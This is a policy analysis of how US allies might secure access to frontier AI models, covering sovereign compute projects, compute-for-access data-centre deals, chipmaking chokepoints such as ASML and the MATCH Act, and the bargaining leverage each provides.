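The allies could afford the project, which Leicht roughly estimates would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Japan and South Korea alone pledged nearly twice Leicht's total for tariff relief. Most of that money is supposed to be repaid with interest, though, whereas an allied model might fall behind and earn nothing. The project's annual spending would be less than a fifth of what the five largest American technology investors may spend in 2026.

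The gigafactories would cost about 7% of Leicht's figure, and many companies and researchers would share them. They would help Europe run and adapt open-weight models, but the current plan is far too small to produce a European rival to Claude.

Noetra has enough chips to train a good model quickly, but a frontier model could take much longer. If each of its 27,500 GPUs performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 during training, together they would perform about 9.5 × 10²³ operations a day. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which Noetra could match in about ten days. Matching the computation used for GPT-5 would take about 70 days, and for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about 17 months. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and newer chips would shorten all these times.

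These times cover one successful training run. Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, as well as skilled researchers and good data. Still, Japan seems to have enough chips to train a respectable model, or it could use them to run an existing one. If each copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 chips, Noetra's chips could run more than a thousand copies. That would be a useful national fallback at a small fraction of the price of a frontier project.

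South Korea's programme shows how hard full independence is. The government chose five teams in 2025 to build national models, then dropped Naver's team in January 2026 after finding that it had reused part of Alibaba's Qwen. Reusing open components is a sensible way to save money, but the resulting model may inherit weaknesses from its source, and calling it national can hide the dependence. Korea has an advantage in hardware, since Nvidia has promised it over nine times Noetra's number of chips.

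All these projects reduce dependence on American model companies but leave allies dependent on American chips. For most governments, the best use of a limited budget is probably to buy chips early, keep copies of several open-weight models, and train staff to adapt them. A frontier project makes sense only if many allies share the cost and expect Washington to restrict access for years.

### Why resilience is not the same as leverage

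A fallback makes an ally more resilient, because a US refusal hurts it less. It also helps the ally reject a bad offer. But the ally's leverage also depends on how much a refusal would hurt Washington, and a better fallback can reduce that harm.

In the earlier bargaining example, a better alternative raised the ally's no-deal value from 10 to 25 and its value from a deal from 20 to 27.5. But it also cut the leader's loss if talks failed from 10 to 2.5. An American official who wants to restrict a model for security reasons would then have less reason to hesitate.

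The calculation changes if Washington fears what the ally would use instead. If losing an allied market to Chinese models would reduce the leader's no-deal value from 70 to 50, the ally would get 37.5, and the leader would lose 12.5 if the deal failed. The House chairmen's alarm suggests that this fear is real, and it is strongest when the alternative is Kimi or Qwen. Mistral would also give an ally resilience, but Washington would be much less concerned about losing a customer to France.

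This makes the Chinese option a useful but awkward bargaining tool. Washington has to believe that the ally would adopt Chinese models, and it may not believe a treaty ally that depends on American troops. A public threat could also bring retaliation instead of a better offer. A quieter approach is to make switching technically possible, for example by requiring systems bought under public contracts to work with more than one model. American companies would then know they could lose the business, and the government would not have to threaten anyone.

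A government could test its fallback by running one ministry on open-weight models for a month, without American systems, and recording which tasks fail or take much longer. It should seek guaranteed access to American models for those tasks.

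## Testing the leverage from energy and data-centre sites

A data-centre site might give an American company a reason not to refuse an ally access to its models, whereas an open-weight model limits the damage after a refusal. AI companies need electricity and land faster than the United States can supply them, so a country that has both could ask for something in return. Leicht and Forethought's Tom Davidson both recommend asking for guaranteed access to the best models, an exchange known as a compute-for-access deal. But most allied countries build data centres more slowly than the United States does, and no host is known to have obtained such a guarantee.

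### How short America is of power and sites

Connecting to the American grid can take years. In 2024 Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, found that the typical power plant completed in 2023 had taken about five years from connection request to completion.

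AI companies usually wait much less than that, because they can choose places with spare power or build their own plants. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) has the best comparison between countries. It estimates that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the US, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out early planning, but the ranking is probably right. At Abilene in Texas, OpenAI had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months.

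Speed matters so much because an AI data centre earns a great deal once it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt site over 12 years and found that it would bring in nearly $200 million a month at first. A one-year delay would cost its owner about $550 million over the site's life, while doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million. By that reckoning, a British site that opens ten months later than an American one starts roughly $460 million behind per 100 megawatts, which cheap power could barely make up.

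A host gains leverage only when the American site it competes with is slow. If US projects took a year longer, the US would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada would therefore gain leverage if American queues lengthened, but Germany would first need to speed up its own projects a lot.

American companies have so far kept most of their computing power in the US. They don't publish the share they keep abroad, but Segal's figures for May 2025 give a rough upper limit. The US had 75% of the world's computing power, and countries other than the US and China had 10%. If American companies owned all of both, about 12% of their computing power (10 ÷ 85) would be abroad. The true share is probably lower, because European, Japanese and Gulf companies own some of that 10%.

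Most of the new capacity is going to the US as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Large projects exist outside the US, such as Google's €13 billion plan for Finland and gigawatt-scale sites in France and Australia, but the French and Australian sites will at best match what the leaders built years earlier.

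Anthropic's accounts give the clearest sign that computing capacity is scarce. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Leicht had earlier described the company looking for spare capacity, including at its rival xAI. Barczentewicz's *Build, don’t block* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that on-demand GPU rentals had sold out and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open through August and September 2026.

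This shows that companies will pay heavily for chips that are already running, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay for foreign land. An ally that signs a deal today can offer computing power only in two or three years. If chips and memory are the main shortage, an empty building with a grid connection won't help much. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it may need computing power far less urgently by the time a new British site opens in 2029. The gas plants in Ohio and Texas that Japan and South Korea are funding should also be running by then.

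Even so, sites are one area where allied leverage has probably grown since 2023, when American companies had little need to look abroad for power. That leverage may shrink again once American power supply catches up with demand, but nobody knows when that will happen because demand is rising too.

### What a compute-for-access deal contains

Leicht's version has three main clauses. The host provides cheap or guaranteed electricity, the company promises access to its frontier models, and the company loses the electricity if it breaks the promise. Each clause needs more work than the short description suggests.

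Governments can offer data-centre owners more by helping them open sooner than by subsidising their electricity. In the Carnegie model, doubling the electricity price over a site's whole life would cost the owner $441 million per 100 megawatts. Free electricity would be worth about the same amount, which is less than the value of opening a year earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against energy subsidies for such a profitable industry and recommend faster permits for projects that meet set conditions. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a host able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get access in return. But a government cannot take back a fast permit once the site is built, so it still needs a supply contract that it can suspend.

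The company promises commercial parity, with the same release date as in the US. That promise would not have helped allies in June 2026. As Leicht pointed out to 80,000 Hours, nobody in the US could use Fable either, so Anthropic would not have broken the promise. The clause also excludes restricted models such as Mythos.

A launch on the same date also doesn't guarantee enough capacity. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht separates the risk of a complete cut-off from two milder ones, in which a supplier keeps raising its prices or limits supply to use its chips elsewhere. A company could release a model in London and San Francisco on the same morning and then give British customers very little capacity. A careful host would therefore ask for a minimum volume and for prices no higher than American customers pay.

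The penalty is the hardest part to draft. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a party when the law prevents it from performing. With that exception, the penalty would apply only if a company freely chose to exclude a paying market, which is the least likely kind of breach. Without the exception, the company would bear the risk of an order from Washington and want to be paid for it. Leicht accepts that the incentive would have to match this risk, and is optimistic that companies desperate for computing power would agree.

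Switching off a whole site would also harm everyone who uses it, perhaps including the host country's own hospitals, so a threat to impose a smaller penalty would be more believable. If a one-gigawatt site earns $2 billion a month, cutting its power by a quarter could cost the company up to $500 million a month. Withdrawing a subsidy of $30 per megawatt-hour would cost it only about $22 million a month, or roughly 1% of the site's revenue.

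### Who loses more if a one-gigawatt deal breaks

Suppose an American company spends $45 billion on a one-gigawatt site, with $30 billion going on chips and servers and $15 billion on buildings and electrical equipment. The chips and servers lose their value evenly over six years, and the buildings and electrical equipment over 20. The host subsidises the power by $30 per megawatt-hour, or about $260 million a year at full use.

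The host also comes to depend on the models. In this example, its annual output is $1 trillion, and a year without frontier models would cost it 0.2% of that output early on, when few firms rely on them, and 2% after five years. These figures are assumptions, and the two percentages are little better than guesses.

| | Break after one year | Break after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Value left in chips and servers | $25 billion | $5 billion |
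| Value left in buildings and equipment | $14 billion | $11 billion |
| Owner's loss if the whole site stays dark | $39 billion | $16 billion |
| Owner's loss if it has the chips running elsewhere a year later | $19 billion | $16 billion |
| Subsidy the host has paid | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Host's loss from a year without the models | $2 billion | $20 billion |

If the host cuts the power after one year, the owner loses at least $19 billion and the host a little over $2 billion, so the threat is credible. After five years, the owner loses $16 billion and the host about $21 billion. The owner's position has improved because its chips are old and the host's economy has come to depend on the models.

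The subsidy is the smallest thing at stake, so comparing the host and the owner on it alone is misleading and makes the host seem stronger throughout. The owner would also lose revenue, though it could serve some of its customers from other sites.

The host can slow this decline by keeping the right to approve each replacement or expansion, because it can then ask for a new guarantee each time. When the owner replaces its chips after five years, for example, it puts another $30 billion at risk, which brings its stake back to about $41 billion. An ally that signs away those approvals for 20 years at the start will have most of its leverage in the first few years.

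The calculation also assumes that the company that makes the models owns the site, which is often not the case. Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, set out to build Stargate Norway, with OpenAI as a customer. If OpenAI had broken a promise and Norway had cut the power, the builders would have suffered first. The threat works only if the model developer owns the site or would owe its owner a large sum if the power went off.

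### What hosts have received so far

| Host | What the companies planned | What the host got | Guaranteed frontier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI's Stargate UAE | Permission to import advanced chips; a promise of ChatGPT nationwide | None published |
| Norway | 230 megawatts near Narvik, with room to expand | Investment; an aim of priority computing time for local start-ups and researchers | None published |
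| United Kingdom | Stargate UK, with 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later | Other data-centre investment; OpenAI backed out of its part | None published |

The UAE could build fastest and had plenty of money, but it needed American licences, so it used much of its bargaining power to get chips at all. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even getting the chips was a stretch. The UAE also agreed to build or finance data centres in the US at least as powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42, enough to fill about 7% of a one-gigawatt site. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT nationwide in the UAE, it did not say that Emiratis would get each new model at the same time as Americans.

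Norway has cheap hydroelectric power and doesn't need a chip licence, so it could have asked for more. The computing time OpenAI offered would help a start-up train or run its own model, but it gave nobody a right to OpenAI's. OpenAI then went back on part of the plan, and the site became largely a Microsoft project. Britain did worse, as OpenAI retreated from Stargate UK. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI gave copyright rules and energy prices as its reasons. High energy prices are a sign that Britain was not offering what the company most needed.

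Leicht said in the same interview, in summer 2026, that none of the deal frameworks yet included guaranteed access. Most of the commercial contracts are secret, so one of them might include it. But any government that had secured such a guarantee would have had good reason to say so after June 2026, when voters and companies were asking what would happen next time.

The Norwegian and Emirati deals date from 2025, like the tariff deals, so their lack of a guarantee is equally weak evidence of whether hosts could get one. A refusal would be much stronger evidence. If a country that can deliver a gigawatt by 2028 asks several American companies for commercial parity and they all decline, officials should conclude that sites provide less leverage than Leicht thinks.

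### Caffarra's objection and the best reply

Caffarra thinks such deals would weaken Europe even if the companies signed them. Her October 2026 essay on "vassalage" is aimed mainly at Leicht's newer plan to combine American models with European factories, which she treats as an extension of the hosting deals. Both assume that the companies will keep a bargain because they need something from Europe. Caffarra considers the contract secondary to who controls the whole system once model, cloud and customer are tied together. She does not dispute that Europe needs more computing power, but asks why American cloud companies should build it if it is essential infrastructure.

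EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure that Caffarra helped to found, says the capture would happen through bundling. The best American models come with American cloud services, so a company that adopts a model tends to move its data and software to the same cloud, and leaving gets harder each year. The campaign argues that European builders have the technology and the money but too few customers to justify building. A hosting deal would therefore give the next wave of demand to American cloud companies, which already have customers and need the help least.

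Others share parts of this worry. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) warns that the EU's planned acceleration zones for data centres could cement the advantage of American cloud companies unless public buyers are required to favour European suppliers. According to Kaltheuner's summary, the scenario *Europe 2031* calls for a wartime-scale build-out with American cloud providers in exchange for access guarantees. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* argues that it is incoherent to fear American control over access and then propose more American infrastructure as the remedy.

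The best answer comes from Leicht's essay on importing AI, in which he accepts the danger of lock-in and suggests ways to limit it. He recommends that hosts write data-centre deals that don't tie the building to one company's models, buy software that can switch between models, and use several suppliers. He also wants them to keep some secure computing of their own for national security, and a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback. Leicht also argues, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, that shared values and strategic logic have failed to hold alliances steady, so allies need hard mutual dependence. He concedes that this dependence lasts only while allies produce something America wants.

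Leicht's remedies address high prices fairly well but a cut-off less well, because a second American supplier is no help against an order that covers every American company. The remedies would also make the deal less attractive to the company, which wants to build abroad partly to win lasting customers. But if European builders lack customers today, Caffarra's alternative requires somebody to pay for half-empty data centres until demand arrives, and EuroStack itself calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

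A host could answer much of the objection by asking to own some of the chips, in addition to seeking promises. At Abilene, about 100,000 Nvidia chips drew a little over 200 megawatts, so a tenth of a one-gigawatt site could power nearly 50,000 of them, almost twice the size of Japan's Noetra. If the host ran open-weight models on its own chips, it would still have useful computing capacity if the promises were broken. A company's response would also show whether it wants the site for the electricity or mainly for the captive customers.

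### Why control of the site is not control of the models

A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI does not bind the US government. EuroStack doubts that any promise of access would survive an executive order, and Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order supports that doubt. Leicht still expects companies to lobby for their host countries. Davidson thinks Forethought's plan would also appeal to the companies because foreign sites would strengthen their bargaining position against the US government, which had threatened to destroy Anthropic over its limits on surveillance. Washington may prefer to keep the most important computing at home for the same reason.

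The host's control over the machines is also limited. It can stop the company from using the site by cutting the power or seizing the building, but it cannot make the company provide the service. The company can hold the passwords and encryption keys elsewhere, delete its models remotely and stop supporting the software. Seized chips might run an open-weight model if the host's engineers could get them working, but they would not give the host a copy of Claude.

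Davidson suggests a drastic version of this power for a much later stage, when the US is close to superintelligence. Allies would have "kill switches" on American data centres and could destroy them if the US withdrew access. For most allies, this would mean threatening the country whose troops defend them. Forethought's plan reserves the idea for a world that fully recognises what such AI could do.

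Foreign sites can also become targets. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Code, clouds, satellite* recounts that Iranian drones struck large data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate of a nineteen-fold rise in the price of Gulf war insurance, to $5 million per $100 million of cover. In their long-war scenario, the UAE drops from first place to sixth. This helps Canada or Norway, which can offer safety as well as power. But northern Europe also carries risk, since Norway and Finland border Russia.

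Competition between hosts probably limits leverage more than any of this. A company will pay a host only for what it offers beyond the next-best site. If Finland could open a one-gigawatt site a year before an American one, but Canada could open one nine months before, Finland's advantage would be three months. In the Carnegie model, three months is worth about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, compared with $5.5 billion for the full year. Every new host that speeds up its permits reduces Finland's advantage further.

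Allies could adopt a common clause under which none of them would approve a large American site without commercial parity. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a broader coalition that would pool Canadian and Norwegian energy with other allied assets in exchange for frontier access. A common clause would be easier to agree on than a joint project, because each country could keep its own investors and planning laws. The Gulf states would have no reason to join, so the burden on companies would have to be small enough that they did not build there instead. Commercial parity is a fairly small burden, since the companies usually want to sell in these markets anyway.

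### Finland's order to stop work on Google's sites

In October 2026 Finland stopped work on part of Google's largest investment in Europe. Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026) reported that the country's licensing authority had ordered a halt at Muhos and Kajaani by 23 October. Contractors had been clearing trees since March, before the legally required environmental assessments were complete. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported that they had felled an estimated 250,000 trees by the time of the order. Google said it had relied on forestry law, and agreed to comply with the order.

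The order was limited. EconoTimes' *Finland Pauses Major Google Data-Center Site Preparation, Orders Muhos Water Plan* noted that planning, measurements and soil studies could continue. The company had until 5 November to produce a water plan for Muhos, and the authorities expected both assessments to be finished by the end of the year.

The Finnish order does show that an American company will obey an allied regulator on allied soil, even with €13 billion of investment planned. But the authority was enforcing a rule that applies to every developer, as the environment minister, Sari Multala, said, and Finland wasn't asking for better terms on anything. The authority could not lawfully have dropped the assessment in exchange for access to Google's Gemini models. The order would have been just as likely whether allied leverage had peaked or was still rising, so it should not change an official's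 estimate at all.

If anything, the halt may weaken Finland's position slightly, because investors value speed and will remember the delay. Finland would test its leverage by offering Google something it is free to withhold, such as priority for a new grid connection, and asking for guaranteed access to Gemini in return.

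## Testing the leverage from allied chipmaking

AI data centres need the same chips wherever they are built, including in the United States. American companies such as Nvidia design most of these chips, but Taiwanese factories make most of the processors, South Korean companies make most of the memory, and both rely on Dutch machines, German optics and Japanese chemicals. These supplies are probably the most valuable thing US allies could withhold in a dispute over frontier AI, and the AI boom has made them more valuable since 2023. But no ally is known to have withheld them from the United States. In early December 2026 the Netherlands was instead trying to stop Congress from deciding where the leading Dutch maker of chipmaking machines may sell.

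### Where AI chips depend on allied firms

To make a processor, a factory coats a silicon disc (a wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto it, and other machines etch the pattern into the silicon. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, and those with the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it working.

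| Step | Allied share | Nearest substitute for the US | Time to replace | When a halt would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | None; American start-ups have unproven designs | Over 10 years | After about a year |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss (Germany), 100% | None | Over 10 years | After about a year |
| EUV photoresist | Japanese firms, about 90% | A dry resist from Lam Research (US); Korean suppliers | 2 to 4 years | Within months |
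| Machines that coat wafers with resist | Tokyo Electron (Japan), about 90% | Smaller Japanese and Korean makers | 3 to 5 years | After about a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | Micron (US), which makes most of its memory in Asia | 3 to 5 years | Within weeks |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | US factories of TSMC, Samsung and Intel | 5 years or more | Within weeks |

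The shares are approximate figures for 2025, except those for ASML and Zeiss. The times are rough judgements based on how long similar products and factories have taken. For example, ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with its EUV machines until about 2019. If AI greatly speeds up engineering, all these times will shrink.

The Dutch and German supplies are the hardest to replace, but a halt would take the longest to hurt, because a factory that already has its EUV machines can keep running without new deliveries. Refusing to service the machines would hurt sooner. Servicing and upgrades brought in about €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. South Korea and Japan could do damage much faster, because factories use up memory and photoresist continuously. None of these countries could act as fast as the United States did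 with its order of June 2026, which took effect within hours.

A Dutch halt to ASML deliveries would also hurt other allies first. ASML got only about 16% of its 2025 revenue from the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Most American AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea. To put pressure on Washington, the Dutch government would have to stop deliveries to TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would probably object.

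### Why the supplies are worth more but harder to use

ASML said in October that its planned capacity to build chipmaking machines would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It may add another 30% in 2028, for a total of about 110 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some customers already want to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

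Memory is scarce too. ASML's 2025 annual report says memory prices rose at the end of that year to their highest level in at least a decade. When every supplier has a queue, a buyer that loses its place cannot easily go elsewhere. In the bargaining formula, the shortage lowers the leader's no-deal value, so it should help the allies while it lasts.

American factories are slowly reducing Taiwan's advantage. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, though the first wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had proposed that the US make half of the chips it gets from Taiwan. Taiwan's government refused, but in January 2026 it accepted a tariff deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in America. Each new factory in Arizona makes Taiwan's own factories slightly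 less necessary but increases the need for Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist.

All of them are now in a weaker legal position. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington can control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology or software. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, explains that ASML develops and builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American firm Cymer. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that Tokyo Electron's tools also rely on American technology. If either company defied the rule, Washington could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

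The rule can forbid ASML to sell to China but can't force it to sell to America, so it weakens a threat to switch customers much more than a threat to stop deliveries. The US could respond to a halt by withholding the light source, which would leave ASML unable to build EUV machines for anyone. Both sides would lose the supply of new EUV machines, and ASML would also lose a large part of its sales.

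### What allies gave up and what they received

The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports several times, always under American pressure. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, it withdrew a licence to send EUV machines to China. In 2023 it extended the controls to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue at the time, according to Casteels. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. In January 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection systems to its controls.

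In return, the Netherlands and Japan mostly kept control of their own licensing. Innovation Origins reported that the US had itself restricted exports of one older ASML model, the NXT:1980i, to a limited number of Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought that model under its own licensing. Three months later the US extended its rule on foreign-made chip tools, but exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan because their controls were similar. Both countries were also exempt from the Diffusion Rule's caps on chip imports, but so were some countries that control no chokepoint in chipmaking. Neither country got a guarantee of access to AI models, and neither is known to have asked for one.

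South Korea had less choice. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM to China, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in Korea. Both companies also have factories in China that need American tools, which gave Washington a second way to hurt them. The US had given them open-ended permission to supply these factories, but withdrew it in August 2025 and offered approval one year at a time. Korea's lead in memory did not protect its companies from these measures.

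In 2025, partly because of American pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and appliances. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico, according to CSIS. Nexperia's chips are cheap and easy to design, yet losing them stopped car production within weeks. Leverage can therefore come from ordinary parts that run out quickly, as well as from machines nobody else can build.

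Allies have occasionally withheld chip supplies, but not from the United States. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended them two days later. Japan went further in 2019, and the case, though small, is the best evidence of what happens to an allied chokepoint after its owner uses it. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept producing and found other suppliers. Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, days after Seoul announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims without requiring Japanese companies to pay. This was largely what Japan had wanted, but it took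 almost four years and a new Korean president, and by then Japan's chemical companies had lost some of their best customers.

China more clearly succeeded in using its leverage, and did so against Washington. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that ASML and many other manufacturers need for magnets. In the trade agreement that followed, both countries agreed to one-year suspensions. China suspended its controls, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. A supplier can win a concession from the US, but China had shown that it would accept economic damage, and it does not rely on American troops.

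### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon remove much of the choice that the Netherlands and Japan still have. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, and a House committee approved it by 36 votes to eight. According to its Senate sponsor, the bill would stop all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to factories run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American ones to their companies. The committee's version also requires annual reviews for five years of which equipment counts as a chokepoint, so the list could keep growing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

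Supporters argue that allied controls have gaps. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says Chinese companies have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them to make advanced chips. These machines need constant servicing, so it expects a ban could make Huawei's existing ones obsolete within a few years. This is a reasonable security argument, and some Dutch officials may privately share the concern, but it doesn't justify Congress making the decision for them.

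The MATCH Act would hurt ASML less than it would have in 2023. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), down from 27% in 2025. That would be about €8 billion if fourth-quarter sales match the third quarter's, close to the maximum loss of $9 billion given in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). Customers elsewhere would probably buy some of the spare capacity. The Netherlands would therefore lose less by giving way than it would have before the AI boom, although the boom has also made ASML more important to the US.

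The Dutch government has objected more strongly than in earlier disputes. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He added that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it. *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that France, other large EU states and the European Commission have backed the Dutch, and that Brussels is considering retaliation. On 5 December, the same outlet's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

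These efforts may fail. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a vote is likely in mid-December, and the bill has almost no chance of defeat while the two remain linked. European retaliation is also uncertain. When Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland in January, the EU had no majority for using its strongest trade weapon, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, according to OSW, a Polish research institute.

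No Dutch minister appears to have threatened to delay machines bound for American chipmakers, or to have asked for access to AI models in return for tighter controls. If the bill passes unchanged, a monopoly on EUV machines will have failed to protect even ASML's own sales to China. That would be fairly strong evidence that Dutch leverage is hard to use, but weaker evidence that it has declined recently, because the Netherlands also gave way in 2019 and 2023. If Congress drops the bill or exempts the Netherlands, European pressure may have worked, though officials should first check whether the White House or American companies had asked for the same thing.

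### Davidson's threat and Brookings' restraint

Davidson's Forethought plan would have allies use chip supplies openly as leverage. They would keep sending chips to the United States only while it gave them access to frontier AI good enough for their security, and would threaten to turn to China if it refused. The plan assumes that Washington needs allied help to beat China and would therefore fear losing that help more than losing some customers.

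Leicht has suggested a milder exchange if allies build their own frontier model. The allies would expand production of chip machinery and memory and supply them only to the American side, and in return they could buy some of the finished chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the project would need roughly three million Blackwell-class chips, and that any threats should target Nvidia as well as the government, so that the company has its own reason to want a deal. This exchange is more believable than an embargo because both sides could gain from it.

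Brookings advises against using chipmaking supplies as pressure, arguing that each side's ability to hurt the other is already a reason for restraint. The June order weakens this argument because it covered the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea along with everyone else, despite unspoken American dependence on their supplies. Still, officials were reacting to a security flaw in a single model, and might be more careful before imposing a long ban on every American model.

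The biggest obstacle to Davidson's plan is that the allies depend on the United States for defence. Japan and South Korea host American troops, the Netherlands relies on NATO, and Taiwan needs American weapons to deter China. A Taiwanese threat to supply China with advanced chips would not be credible, because China claims Taiwan's territory. Japan and South Korea would also strengthen a neighbouring military power if they supplied China. The Netherlands would face the least direct risk in turning to China, but it has the company most exposed to American rules.

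Carrying out the threat would also hurt the supplying country's own firms. If the Netherlands stopped EUV exports for six months, ASML would hold back about 32 machines. RTÉ puts the price at up to $300 million each, so the delayed sales could reach nearly $10 billion. European buyers could not take the machines instead, because ASML earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe. The company would recover most of the money if the halt ended quickly, but its customers would have a strong reason to finance a competitor, as Korea's chipmakers did for their chemicals.

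Finally, the governments most worried about access lack the best chokepoints. France and Canada spoke up after the June cut-off, and Britain wants an international agreement, but none of them could stop chip production. Japan and South Korea could, yet Leicht thinks they still feel fairly good about their relations with Washington. Within the EU, export control is mainly a national power. Casteels argues that Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time, so "Europe's" chokepoint is really Dutch. The countries that want access could change this by sharing the cost, for example through an EU fund to compensate ASML for lost sales, but nobody has created one.

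The allies would gain little by turning to China. Chinese companies already publish the weights of their best models, so an ally can use them without selling China anything. Beijing also wants to replace foreign chip tools and would buy Dutch machines only until it could make its own. A deal for access to Chinese models would be worth more if China stopped releasing weights, but the allies would then depend on a supplier that had just shown it could cut them off.

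A threat by the Netherlands and Japan not to tighten their controls on China any further would be much smaller and easier to believe. They would not have to stop any deliveries, and their companies would keep earning money. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, similarly argue that America's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that Washington could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule instead. He is probably right about sales, because ASML can't risk losing its American parts. But willing partners also share information and watch for smuggling. When Lutnick told ASML in mid-2026 that an EUV machine may have reached China, the company replied that it could account for every machine remotely. Washington would find it harder to check such suspicions without Dutch help.

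The MATCH Act therefore matters for access to AI as well as for ASML. The allies' easiest threat is to refuse to match American controls, and the act would remove most of that threat by making the controls automatic if they refuse. Until the 150 days run out, The Hague and Tokyo could still offer to adopt matching controls willingly, which would save Washington a long dispute. In exchange, they could ask for a written exemption from any future ban on models, like the one they already have for chips. This would respect Brookings' warning better than an embargo would, and it would use the supply chain in a way Davidson's plan requires. The request would also be modest, since Washington already trusts both countries with the chips.

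### Factories, industrial data and robots

Allies may also have leverage after the chips are made, because AI needs factories and skilled workers to produce most goods. Davidson thinks this could keep allies economically relevant as long as they have access to frontier AI. But AI companies would also have to keep only a small part of the value their models create, which is plausible if several of them sell similar models and compete on price. And most of the factories, skilled workers and trusted brands that AI needs would have to be outside the United States.

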